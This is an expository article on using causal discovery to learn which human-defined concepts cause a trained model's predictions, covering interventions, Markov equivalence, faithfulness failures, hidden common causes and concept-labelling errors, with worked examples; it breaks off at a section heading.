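# Learning causal graphs that relate human-defined concepts to a model's outputs from observational data

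## Concepts, model outputs and the graph that relates them

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring which variables influence which others from observational data rather than experiments. Since about 2020, researchers have applied these methods to trained prediction models, such as image classifiers, to learn which human-defined concepts cause a model's predictions and which are only correlated with them. A concept is a property of the input that people can name and recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing, fluid in a lung, or the length of a text. The methods take recorded concept labels and predictions as data and produce a graph whose arrows represent causation.

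The predictions of a neural network that sorts photographs of birds into groups such as sparrows and orioles may correlate with both wing pattern and wing colour, since birds of one kind tend to share both. An auditor wants to know which of the two would change the prediction if changed alone. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) studied such a classifier in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, and their analysis identified wing pattern as a likely cause of the output and wing colour as not a cause. A method that highlights the influential regions of a photograph could hardly have distinguished the two, because pattern and colour are on the same patch of wing.

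Their notation works for the whole subject. X is the raw input, a long list of low-level values such as pixels or words. Z = (Z₁, …, Zₚ) is a much shorter list of concepts. Y is the true label, here the bird's actual kind, and Ŷ = f(X) is the model output, which the trained function f computes from X alone. A concept label is the recorded value of a concept for one input, and it may be wrong. Sani and colleagues assume that the true label influences the concepts, concepts may influence one another, the concepts influence the pixels, and the pixels determine the output. The output doesn't influence any of the other variables, since a prediction about a photograph does not change the bird in it.

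The true label Y and the model's prediction Ŷ are easy to confuse, but they relate differently to the input x. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the input always causes the prediction but is rarely a cause of the true label. For example, a photograph of a sparrow does not cause the bird to be a sparrow. They treat the true label either as another concept that causes the input or as a variable that shares causes with it. They also add a term w for everything in the input that the concepts z leave out, so that x = α(z, w). The concepts then affect the model's output only through x.

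Auditors often have only recorded labels and predictions to work with. A company may keep its model private, which rules out retraining it or reading its inner layers, but the method of Sani and colleagues needs only the predicted values. Experiments are very persuasive where they are possible. Sani and colleagues recount how users of Google's image-labelling service found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", and that the label became "monocular" after a crude edit turned the skin light beige. (Google apologised and revised the system, but denied any evidence of systemic bias.) However, few concepts are as easy to edit as skin colour, and an auditor who has only a file of past predictions cannot run such experiments. In these cases, the auditor has to use observational data, which consist of inputs, concept labels and outputs as they occurred.

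### Graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables joined by arrows, with no path along the arrows that returns to its start. An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B relative to the other variables in the graph. The graph represents a set of equations, each of which gives one variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some noise.

An intervention, written do(Z = z), sets the variable Z to the value z from outside the system. It replaces the equation for Z with the constant z, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes every arrow into Z from the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference between intervention and observation with a barometer. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so a storm is more probable given a low reading (P(storm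 | low reading) > P(storm)). Forcing the needle down by hand breaks its link with the pressure and leaves the probability of a storm unchanged (P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm)).

An invented set of 1,000 bird photographs shows the same thing. It contains 500 striped wings and 500 plain ones, and 80 per cent of the striped wings and 20 per cent of the plain ones are brown. The classifier outputs "sparrow" for 90 per cent of striped wings and 10 per cent of plain ones, whatever their colour. Of the 500 brown wings, 400 are striped and 100 are plain, so the classifier outputs "sparrow" for 360 + 10 = 370 of them, or 74 per cent. For wings of other colours the share is 26 per cent. Someone going by association would report a gap of 48 percentage points and call colour important.

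If we recolour every wing brown without changing the patterns, the classifier outputs "sparrow" for 450 + 50 = 500 photographs, or 50 per cent. Recolouring every wing to something other than brown also gives 50 per cent. The average causal effect of brown wings, E[Ŷ | do(brown)] − E[Ŷ | do(not brown)] with Ŷ = 1 for "sparrow", is therefore zero. The corresponding effect of pattern is 80 percentage points, provided that nothing else influences both pattern and output.

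### What independence tests can and cannot separate

Nobody changed the wings' colours experimentally, so the auditor has to look for evidence of the causal structure in the data, most importantly conditional independences. Two variables A and B are independent given a third variable C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A: P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). In the example, colour and output are dependent overall (74 per cent against 26) but independent given pattern, because the model outputs "sparrow" for striped wings 90 per cent of the time, whatever their colour.

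Three small patterns of arrows account for most of what such tests can reveal. In a *chain*, A → B → C, the middle variable passes the influence on. Rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distances, so rain and braking distance are dependent, but they are independent among equally wet roads. In a *fork*, A ← B → C, the middle variable influences the other two. Pressure has this role in the barometer example, where the reading and the storm are dependent but become independent given the pressure. A *collider* is a variable on a path that both neighbouring arrows point into, like B in A → B ← C. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank will each stop a car from starting. The two faults are independent across all cars, but among cars that will not start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery. Holding the middle variable fixed therefore removes a dependence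 in the chain and the fork, and creates one in the collider.

A chain and a fork therefore imply the same conditional independences. Such graphs are called *Markov equivalent*, and no independence test can distinguish them, however large the sample. Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a graphical criterion for equivalence in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states it, two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton (the same connections, ignoring direction) and the same v-structures (colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them).

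The following three graphs have the same skeleton and no v-structure, and all of them fit the 1,000 photographs perfectly.

| Graph | Colour and output, given pattern | "Sparrow" after do(brown) | "Sparrow" after do(not brown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour → pattern → Ŷ | independent | 74% | 26% |
| colour ← pattern → Ŷ | independent | 50% | 50% |
| colour ← pattern ← Ŷ | independent | 50% | 50% |

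So the same records are compatible with a 48-point effect of colour and with no effect. Background knowledge rules out the last graph, because the output causes none of the concepts (the *output constraint*). In both remaining graphs, pattern causes the output, but they differ on whether colour does, which was half of the auditor's question. A biologist might settle this by ruling out an arrow from colour to pattern.

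Recording another concept might settle the arrow's direction too. Suppose that some concept D has a direct connection with pattern and none with colour. If D and colour are independent overall but dependent given pattern, then pattern is a collider between them, and among DAGs the arrow must run from colour to pattern. Search algorithms rely on colliders to orient arrows, so a set of concepts that contains few of them will leave many arrows undecided. Observational data cannot in general single out one DAG, so *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses outside knowledge to orient the arrows that the data leave undecided.

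The bird's kind, Y, influences both colour and pattern. If the analyst leaves it out of the data, the structure colour ← Y → pattern → Ŷ is another candidate, because it produces the same independence. An unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones is called a hidden common cause. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) notes that independence tests still cannot distinguish equivalent graphs in the wider class that allows for hidden common causes.

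### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

The phrase "causal graph of the concepts" can refer to three things. An example with smoking, cough and a diagnosis of lung cancer will illustrate the differences.

One graph describes the world. It has arrows from smoking to lung cancer, from lung cancer to coughing, and from smoking directly to coughing, since smoking can cause a cough without cancer. A syrup that stops a patient's cough does not change the cancer.

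Another graph describes what changes the output of a particular trained model. For example, a network that reads doctors' notes and predicts a diagnosis might respond to any mention of a cough and ignore every mention of smoking. Its graph would then contain the arrow cough → Ŷ, and giving the patient cough syrup would lower the predicted risk without making the patient healthier. An accurate explanation of the network has to include this arrow, even though it makes no medical sense. Bjøru and colleagues therefore assume nothing about how well the model performs, since explaining a bad model is at least as important as explaining a good one.

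If the patient had never smoked, he would probably cough less, which would change the notes and might change the same network's output. Deleting only the word "smoker" from the notes would not change the output, because the network ignores that word. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish these two interventions by using separate symbols for the true features of an object and the corresponding values fed into the algorithm. In the graphs that Sani and colleagues learn, a concept counts as a cause of the output if it influences the output by any route, including through other concepts, so smoking would count as a cause under that definition.

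The remaining graph shows how a model is built to compute its output. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the input and then computes its output from them. In the standard design, every concept has an arrow straight to the output and no arrows connect the concepts, as in smoking → Ŷ ← cough. The designer specifies this graph, so it doesn't have to be discovered. De Felice and colleagues warn that a reader could mistake it for a graph of the world and conclude that reducing coughing would reduce cancer. They propose arranging the model's concepts along a graph of real-world mechanisms, a property they call causal reliability. This brings the model's structure closer to how the disease works, but it doesn't explain why the network that reads doctors' notes produces its outputs.

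When an analyst runs causal discovery on Z and Ŷ together, the resulting graph mixes two of these. Arrows between concepts describe the world, while arrows into Ŷ depend on the trained model. Bjøru and colleagues, for example, explained a classifier of celebrity faces using a causal model of the concepts. Setting "young" to false in that model raises the probability of grey hair and of glasses. These change the picture, which may change the predicted age. An error in the arrows between concepts can thus produce a wrong answer about the classifier even when the arrows into Ŷ are right.

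### Explanation as an answer to what-if questions

The motivation for such a graph comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, as Sani and colleagues present it, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. A good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Sani and colleagues use this idea to explain a model's behaviour across a population of inputs, not why one particular photograph received its label.

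Woodward counts a change to X as an intervention only if it alone determines X, does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, is not caused by something that affects Y in that way, and leaves the other causes of Y unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a useless drug whose administration makes patients feel better. Giving patients the drug is followed by recovery, but it does not count as an intervention because the act of giving it affects recovery by a route other than the drug. Recolouring a wing so clumsily that the stripes blur would fail as an intervention on colour for the same reason.

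Measures of association cannot supply explanations of this kind, because they are symmetric and explanation is not. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way round. Measures of association can also make irrelevant facts look explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* repeats an old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, though he would not have become pregnant without them either. Most "feature importance" scores in machine learning capture some form of association between a feature and the output, so they would count wing colour as important because of its 48 points.

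Philosophers have raised two objections to Woodward's account that bear on this work. The first is that the account is circular, because its definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause". The usual reply is that one can know that a change to X met the conditions for an intervention without yet knowing whether X causes Y, which is why experiments can be informative. The second objection is that if an explanation is better the more what-if questions it lets us answer, then a description in pixels should be better than any description in concepts, because it lets us answer every question about f.

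I think Sani and colleagues' practical reason for using concepts instead of pixels is enough for an auditor. Changing one background pixel usually makes no difference to the output, whereas changing the whole background or the lighting may change it dramatically, and people can recognise those changes and act on them. The drawback is that a hand-picked list of concepts may share any number of hidden common causes with the output, which the pixels cannot, because the output is a function of them.

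## The assumptions under which data can reveal causes

An independence test shows whether variables vary together, but an arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what an intervention would do. Inferring arrows from test results therefore requires assumptions about how causes produce data. Some of these assumptions hold better for a trained model's output than for most variables in science, because we know that a function computes the output from the input alone. Others hold less well, partly because the auditor works with a short list of concepts instead of the input, and partly because training can shape a model in ways that make the tests fail.

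### The causal Markov condition

Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once we know its direct causes. The condition applies to sets of variables that include every common cause of their members. If two variables in such a set are dependent, an analyst can infer that one causes the other or that a third variable in the set causes both.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines show that when two linearly related variables may have a hidden common cause, any correlation between them is compatible with any size of effect of one on the other. For example, the correlation could be 0.9 when there is no effect, or zero when the effect is large.

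For a model output, the condition holds almost by construction, since nothing else can add information about Ŷ once we know every pixel. The training images are an exception, because their recorded labels helped to set the function f. A network that has memorised a mislabelled photograph, for example, will output the wrong label again. Across the training images, the label therefore influences the output through training as well as through what the photograph shows. An auditor can avoid this by using only inputs that were not used in training.

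### How a short list of concepts creates hidden common causes

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, and it is the one that Sani and colleagues are least willing to make. They write the process that generates the data as four equations:

- Y ~ P
- Zᵢ* = gᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ*, εᵢ)
- Xⱼ = hⱼ(direct causes of Xⱼ, νⱼ)
- Ŷ = f(X)

Influence runs from label to concepts to pixels to output. The true label Y has no causes in the system, and the noise terms ε and ν are all independent of one another. The asterisk marks the full set of concepts that shape the picture. The auditor has recorded only some of them, Z.

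An unrecorded concept can make another concept appear to affect the output. Suppose half the patients in a set of X-rays have pneumonia. Fluid appears in 80 per cent of the images from patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the others. A cloudy patch appears in the same proportions, independently of fluid within each group. The network outputs "pneumonia" exactly when there is a cloudy patch. An auditor who has recorded only fluid will find the output "pneumonia" for 68 per cent of images with fluid and 32 per cent of images without it, although fluid has no effect on the output.

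Ŷ depends only on the pixels, but this doesn't help because the auditor's file doesn't contain them, so the cloudy patch in the image becomes an unrecorded route from the disease to the output. Recording the true label would remove the 36-point gap, because the output is "pneumonia" for 80 per cent of sick patients, whether or not they have fluid. Recording the label would not be enough if cloudy patches also made fluid more likely, since the patch would then be a hidden common cause of fluid and output. As Sani and colleagues note, someone who doesn't know that lighting affects a network will not put lighting on the list.

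Sani and colleagues describe a process in which the true label Y causes the concepts, which looks wrong for many applications. If the concept is smoking and the label is lung cancer, for example, the concept causes the label. However, their search does not rely on the direction of the arrow between concept and label, because they leave Y out of the learned graph and allow hidden common causes anywhere among the concepts and the output.

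### A relevant concept with a score of zero

Missing concepts also affect explanation methods that already take causation into account. Sani and colleagues show this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's prediction among its features. The method takes one input, sets the features to their values in that input one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from setting that feature, taken over all possible orders. In the causal version that Janzing and colleagues proposed, setting a feature means intervening on it.

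The example has three concepts and the output

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂.

Z₃ is a common cause of Z₁ and the output. For an input where Z₁ equals its average, z₁ = E[Z₁], setting Z₁ has the following effects on the expected output.

| Concepts already set | Weight | Change from setting Z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | −μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃) |
| Z₂ | 1/6 | −μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃) |
| Z₃ | 1/6 | 0 |
| Z₂ and Z₃ | 1/3 | 0 |

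When Z₃ is free to vary, it varies with Z₁, which raises or lowers the average of their product. Setting Z₁ removes this dependence, which is why the covariance appears in the upper rows. The Shapley value of Z₁ is the weighted average, −½μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃), which equals −0.3 when μ₀ = 1 and the covariance is 0.6.

If the auditor never recorded Z₃, the Shapley value of Z₁ becomes (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), which is zero for this input, even though Z₁ is a cause of the output and the correct calculation gives it a non-zero score.

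The calculation establishes that the score of a recorded concept can depend on whether someone recorded a different one, and the auditor cannot see this from the score. The example is narrower than it first appears, because a zero for an average input is poor evidence of irrelevance even with a complete list of concepts. If μ₀ is zero, so that the concepts do not interact, the correct Shapley value is also zero whenever Z₁ is at its average, even though each unit of Z₁ still moves the output by μ₁. The zero in the example also depends on how Sani and colleagues treat the missing concept, which they hold at its value z₃ in every term instead of letting it vary.

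### Feedback and selection

Using a DAG assumes that no variable influences itself through others. This is safe for a single prediction but may not be over time. If a hospital's model flags a patient, doctors may treat her, and her next X-ray will show less fluid. A dataset that pools such X-rays without dates contains influences in both directions between fluid and the model's output. Dates remove the cycle, since today's output affects only tomorrow's fluid. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, obtains acyclic graphs by giving each variable a time, and sets aside systems in equilibrium, for which a cyclic graph would be more natural. Some medical concepts may form such systems. If inflammation and fluid sustain each other, for example, a single X-ray shows only the current state of that process.

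Forbidding arrows out of the outcome is safe when the outcome is the model's output, but not when it is the true label. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) applies this constraint to the recorded outcome in data on Titanic passengers and on diabetes. Surviving a shipwreck cannot change a passenger's age, but diabetes does raise blood glucose, so in medical data the constraint can forbid a true arrow.

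Most searches also assume that no variable in the graph affects which cases end up in the dataset. Suppose that fluid and cloudy patches each appear in half of all X-rays, independently of each other, and that a model flags every X-ray with at least one of them. If the dataset contains only flagged X-rays, half of those with fluid also have a cloudy patch, while all of those without fluid have one. The model's output is a collider because both findings affect it, and including only flagged X-rays holds it fixed. A search on this dataset would find a connection between fluid and cloudy patches that doesn't exist among patients.

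Selecting cases by their true label, Y, can be harmless. Sani and colleagues discarded photographs of the more common bird groups to make the groups roughly equal in size. If Y has no causes, as they assume, this changes the proportions of the groups but not the other equations. That justification does not apply to selecting cases by their concepts, as they did with the X-ray controls.

### Causal faithfulness and effects that cancel

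The causal Markov condition lets us infer independences from missing arrows. Causal faithfulness allows the reverse inference, that there is no arrow between two variables if they are independent or become so given others. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) points out that researchers rely on faithfulness whenever they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small.

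Robins and colleagues give an example in which causal faithfulness fails. Smoking X raises a measure of disease Y with strength b = 0.72. An unrecorded factor Z raises smoking (a = 0.9) and lowers the disease (c = −0.8). The covariance of smoking and disease is b + ac = 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness will conclude that smoking does no harm. The usual defence is that this requires an exact coincidence. The values that satisfy b = −ac form a surface with no volume in the space of possible values, so three numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy the equation.

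But nobody draws a trained model's weights at random from such a distribution. Suppose that a lender's model computes

score = A − 0.5B, where B = 2A + e.

Here A is a protected attribute coded as a number, B is a concept that depends on it, and e is noise independent of A. Substituting for B gives score = A − A − 0.5e = −0.5e, so the score is independent of A. But if two applicants have the same B and their values of A differ by one, their scores also differ by one. Setting A to a different value changes the score only if B is held fixed, because otherwise the direct effect of A and its effect through B cancel.

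A search algorithm that finds A and the score independent because of this cancellation will wrongly remove the arrow between them. If A and e each have variance 1, B and the score have a correlation of about −0.45, and A and the score become dependent given B. This is the pattern of a collider at B, so the algorithm will also put an arrowhead at B on its connection with the score. Since the output constraint forbids an arrow from the score to B, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes will attribute the connection to one of those. It will wrongly conclude that B does not cause the score, when raising B by one actually lowers the score by 0.5.

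Some developers deliberately train for this kind of independence, penalising any correlation between a model's output and a protected attribute A to make the model fairer. For a model of the form score = aA + bB, the covariance with A is (a + 2b)Var(A), which is zero when a = −2b. If B helps to predict the target, training will favour a non-zero b, and a must then be non-zero to cancel it. The score is then uncorrelated with A only because applicants with the same B get different scores depending on A. The argument from volume does not apply here, because training moves the weights towards the surface on which causal faithfulness fails. An auditor looking for discrimination is therefore most likely to encounter this failure of faithfulness in a model whose developers tried to prevent discrimination.

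Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) observe in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that causal faithfulness is not needed if we know the causal order of all the variables in a linear system, because the problem then reduces to testing whether individual coefficients are zero. An auditor knows at least that the output comes last, so with a complete list of concepts they could test whether each concept and the output are dependent given all the other concepts. In the lender's case this would reveal the arrow from A, because A and the score are dependent given B. However, the method requires causal sufficiency, and conditioning on all the other concepts at once takes a lot of data.

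### Concepts that determine one another

Causal faithfulness also fails if one concept fixes the value of another, so Sani and colleagues assume that their list contains no such pair. Suppose every bird in a collection has either striped wings and a striped tail or plain wings and a plain tail, and the network responds to the wings. Once we know whether one is striped, the other adds no information about the output. A search algorithm that tests each concept given the other can therefore delete both connections to the output and leave it with no cause.

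Such pairs are easy to create by accident. If a dataset records sex as two columns, one for male and one for female, each column determines the other. To handle this, Salgado and colleagues run the search twice, leaving out a different column from each group of categories the second time, and merge the two graphs.

A model output carries the same risk because it is a deterministic function of the model's input. If the listed concepts determine Ŷ, as the predicted concepts in a concept bottleneck model do, then Ŷ is constant once we know them all, and so independent of every other variable. This independence is correct if the other variables have no effect of their own. But if a concept such as "looks like a sparrow" nearly duplicates the output, conditioning on it will make the real causes look irrelevant.

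### Near-cancellation and the size of the sample

In a finite sample, a dependence that is almost zero looks the same as one that is exactly zero. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, therefore propose a stronger assumption for linear systems with normally distributed noise. The partial correlation of two variables given a set of others measures the linear relationship that remains after removing the influence of that set. The assumption requires this correlation to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value whenever the graph does not make the two variables independent given that set. With λ = 0, this is ordinary causal faithfulness.

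Uhler and colleagues measured how often random graphs break the stronger assumption. They generated 10,000 graphs at each of several densities and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly 100 per cent of the graphs had at least one partial correlation below a threshold of λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent had one below 0.01, and about 70 per cent had one below 0.001. A sample of size n can support a threshold of the order of 1/√n, so, ignoring constants, these values correspond to samples of 100, 10,000 and a million.

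Violations become more common as the number of concepts grows. For tree-shaped graphs, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of violations is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), where p is the number of variables. Sani and colleagues used 26 bird attributes and one output, so p = 27. For a tree of that size and λ = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94 per cent.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a graph counts as a violation if a single partial correlation is too small, and one failed test may make only one arrow wrong. Many violations also come from weak arrows, which an auditor might not mind missing. When Uhler and colleagues allowed only strong arrows, violations became much rarer in tree graphs. It made little difference in dense graphs, because many paths connect any two variables and strong effects can cancel in many ways. Graphs of concepts that describe the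 same bird or the same lung are likely to be dense.

Robins and colleagues proved a more general limit. If there may be hidden common causes, no procedure for testing causal effects is *uniformly consistent*, whether it uses classical tests, Bayesian methods or scores. This means that we cannot name in advance a sample size that keeps the probability of error low whatever the truth is. For every sample size, there are two distributions that have different causal effects but that we cannot tell apart using a sample of that size. Under the causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness, standard causal discovery procedures do have a weaker property, *pointwise consistency*, which means that for any fixed truth, their probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows.

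An auditor cannot promise that 10,000 images will keep the risk of a wrong arrow below 5 per cent, because the sample size needed depends on how close the true effects come to cancelling, which nobody knows. Zhang and Spirtes show that their stronger assumption restores the guarantee when there are no hidden common causes. They also offer a milder assumption, under which a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect, but the algorithm must then return "no conclusion" more often. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) explores further ways to weaken the assumption by changing the procedure. All of these assumptions replace a claim about exact zeros with a claim about small numbers, which the auditor still has to accept without being able to check.

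### Thin cells

Concepts are usually categories, so testing one while conditioning on others means splitting the data into a cell for each combination of the others' values. Sani and colleagues had 240 X-rays with seven findings, each present or absent. Conditioning on four findings creates 2⁴ = 16 cells with an average of 15 images. Within each cell, the test compares four counts (finding present or absent, output positive or negative), so the average count is below four. Conditioning on all six other findings, which their settings allowed, creates 64 cells with an average of fewer than four images. Real data are also spread unevenly across cells. If four findings were independent and each occurred in 10 per cent of images, we would expect about 157 of the 240 images to have none of them, and the cell with all four would almost certainly be empty.

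Splitting the data into cells makes an independence test less sensitive. Sani and colleagues used a χ² test, which measures how far the counts depart from what independence would predict. For two binary variables, the χ² statistic equals n times the squared correlation, and it must exceed 6.63 at their significance level of 0.01. With 240 images, the sample correlation must therefore be above √(6.63/240), or about 0.17. When the test adds up the statistics from 16 cells, the total must exceed 32.0, so the typical correlation within cells must be above √(32/240), or about 0.37. If the test does not detect dependence, algorithms of this kind treat the variables as independent and delete the connection between them. Small samples therefore produce graphs with too few arrows, and the absence of an arrow from a rare finding is weak evidence that the model does not use it.

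The bird data are larger but have more categories. Conditioning on four attributes with five values each splits the data into 625 cells, so even 3,538 photographs would average fewer than six per cell. Those would then be divided among nine possible outputs and the values of the attribute being tested. Sani and colleagues limited the conditioning sets to four attributes to keep the computation manageable. They had already merged the dataset's 312 binary attributes into 26 broader ones, partly because some combinations of values would otherwise rarely or never occur.

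### What it means to intervene on a concept

The discussion so far assumes that do(Z = z) describes a definite change, which may not be true when Z is a concept that summarises finer details. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented example, a patient has medium total cholesterol if exactly one of the two is high, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends on which one it is. The probability of heart disease is 10 per cent if a diet produces high HDL and low LDL, and 80 per cent if it produces low HDL and high LDL.

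Observational data will still supply a single figure. In the same example, HDL is high in 20 per cent of people and LDL is independently high in 40 per cent, so about 61 per cent of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease. This rate is correct for the population, but it doesn't predict the result of either diet. Spirtes and Scheines add that a randomised trial would not expose the problem, because its results would not show that they depended on how the doctors changed the cholesterol. The ambiguity would be harmless if heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, because both diets would then have the same effect.

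Many concepts used to explain models are ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. In the bird study, one value of wing colour covers rufous, grey, black and brown. Setting the wing to that value could mean painting it black or painting it rufous, and the network may respond differently to the two. Similarly, lengthening a review requires adding particular words, which may change its tone. Unlike with a heart, we can test a model on any picture or text, so the effect of a change is well defined once we specify the whole edited input. But we still have to choose which edited input counts as the same photograph with a different wing colour.

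The list of concepts also affects what counts as an intervention because, as Spirtes notes, whether an action manipulates one variable alone depends on which other variables are in the system. If the list contains colour but not pattern, a recolouring that blurs the stripes counts as an intervention on colour alone, and any effect of the blurred stripes on the output is attributed to colour. Splitting concepts more finely would make the interventions more definite but would also bring back the rare combinations that led Sani and colleagues to merge their attributes.

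## How concepts are labelled, and what labelling errors do to the graph

A causal search is meant to relate concepts to a model's output, but the algorithm receives only labels for those concepts. A person or a program has to label each photograph, for example by deciding whether the wing is striped, and may get it wrong. Even small error rates are enough to add false connections to the graph.

### Where the labels come from

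Sani and colleagues used bird photographs that human annotators had labelled with attributes. When the researchers merged these attributes, they treated missing answers as a separate value, so the pattern on a bird's back can be solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured or missing. If annotators left the back pattern blank whenever the bird faced the camera, "missing" would indicate the bird's pose.

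The labels for the chest X-rays came from radiologists' reports on the images. A finding such as fluid was labelled present if the report contained it and absent otherwise, so anything a radiologist saw but left out was labelled absent. Sani and colleagues give no error rate for either dataset.

Text is easier to label, because a program can compute many of its properties. Robeer, Bex and colleagues did this in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* for a model that classifies the sentiment of Reddit comments. Some of their labels, such as the number of characters, are exact, but others only approximate the concept. For example, they measure joy by counting the words in a comment that a published word list associates with joy, so "no joy at all" could score as joyful.

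A vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, can label any visual concept a user can describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels of three such models with reference labels on computer-generated pictures of simple objects (Shapes3d), photographs of celebrity faces (CelebA) and the bird photographs (CUB). Precision is the share of a model's labels that the reference confirms, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model finds. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

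| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Even the best labels for faces disagreed with the reference labels in about three cases out of ten. The reference labels for Shapes3d are exact because a program generated the images, but those for faces and birds come from people, who also make mistakes. Larger models might do better, but Debole and colleagues left them out because of their cost.

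Another problem with the LLaVA labels is that the prompt gave the model each image's true class before asking about a concept. A model told that the bird is a cardinal can answer "red" even if the image shows a female, which is mostly brown. A concept label produced this way depends on the true class Y through a path that bypasses the concept itself.

An auditor can also train a network to predict concepts from a labelled sample. Debole and colleagues scored such predictors by the probability that they rank an image with the concept above an image without it. Predictors trained on the reference labels scored 0.99 on Shapes3d, 0.91 on birds and 0.75 on faces. Models that relied on vision-language labels scored between 0.25 and 0.79 on birds. Guessing would score 0.5, so the lowest of these figures is doubtful.

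### Why a label is only a stand-in

A concept affects the pixels of a photograph, and an annotator then labels the concept by looking at the photograph, so changing the label from "striped" to "plain" does not change the model's prediction. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* that measured quantities typically do not cause one another, even when the variables they represent do.

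Using a label in place of its concept does no harm if the two always have the same value, but an imperfect label can have different conditional independences from the concept.

Suppose the causal graph is A → B → Ŷ, where Ŷ is the model's output and each variable is 0 or 1. A is 1 for half of 1,000 inputs. B is 1 for 80 per cent of inputs with A = 1 and 20 per cent of the others. Ŷ is 1 for 90 per cent of inputs with B = 1 and 10 per cent of the others. Annotators label A correctly but mislabel B on a random 10 per cent of inputs. The inputs they label B = 1 divide as follows.

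| | Labelled B = 1 | B really is 1 | Output is 1 | Share with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 370 | 360 | 325 | 87.8% |
| A = 0 | 130 | 90 | 85 | 65.4% |

With perfect labels, both shares would be 90 per cent, and a test would correctly find A and the output independent given B. Imperfect labels leave some uncertainty about the true value of B, which A helps to reduce. A therefore still predicts the output given the label for B, and a false edge from A to Ŷ remains in the graph.

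A larger sample makes this worse because it makes a spurious gap easier to detect. The next table shows the gap at different error rates and the sample size at which each gap would be significant in a χ² test at the 0.01 level.

| Errors in the label of B | Gap between A = 1 and A = 0 | Inputs needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | none is enough |
| 1% | 2.9 points | about 6,400 |
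| 5% | 12.9 points | about 380 |
| 10% | 22.5 points | about 140 |
| 20% | 35.3 points | about 65 |

In this example, A influences the output only through B. The edge is correct if it means only that A is a cause by some route, but false if it means that A has a route to the output that bypasses B. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity for unrecorded variables in general. Algorithms that allow for hidden common causes handle this ambiguity by changing the causal interpretation of an edge.

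That interpretation doesn't help with the invented bird photographs, which have the same proportions, with colour as A and pattern as B. If pattern influences colour and not the reverse, colour has no direct or indirect effect on the output. Holding the true pattern fixed removes the 48-point gap between colours, but holding fixed a pattern label with 10 per cent errors only reduces the gap to 22.5 points, so colour would stay on the auditor's list of possible causes. The errors also make pattern, the real cause, look weaker, because the gap between wings labelled striped and plain is 64 points instead of 80.

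Blom and colleagues prove that if measurement errors are random, meaning independent of everything else, conditioning on mismeasured variables cannot make two dependent variables independent unless causal faithfulness fails.

Errors can also remove or reverse arrows. Blom and colleagues examined a chain of three normally distributed variables with errors in the middle one. With 100 observations, when errors made up more than about 30 per cent of the middle variable's measured variance, the tests led their algorithm to reverse the arrow from that variable to the last. The output constraint would prevent this for an arrow into Ŷ, but not for an arrow between concepts. The auditor may get no warning. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) notes that a widely used family of search algorithms can produce a wrong graph even when the test results contain no conflicts.

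### Correcting for errors

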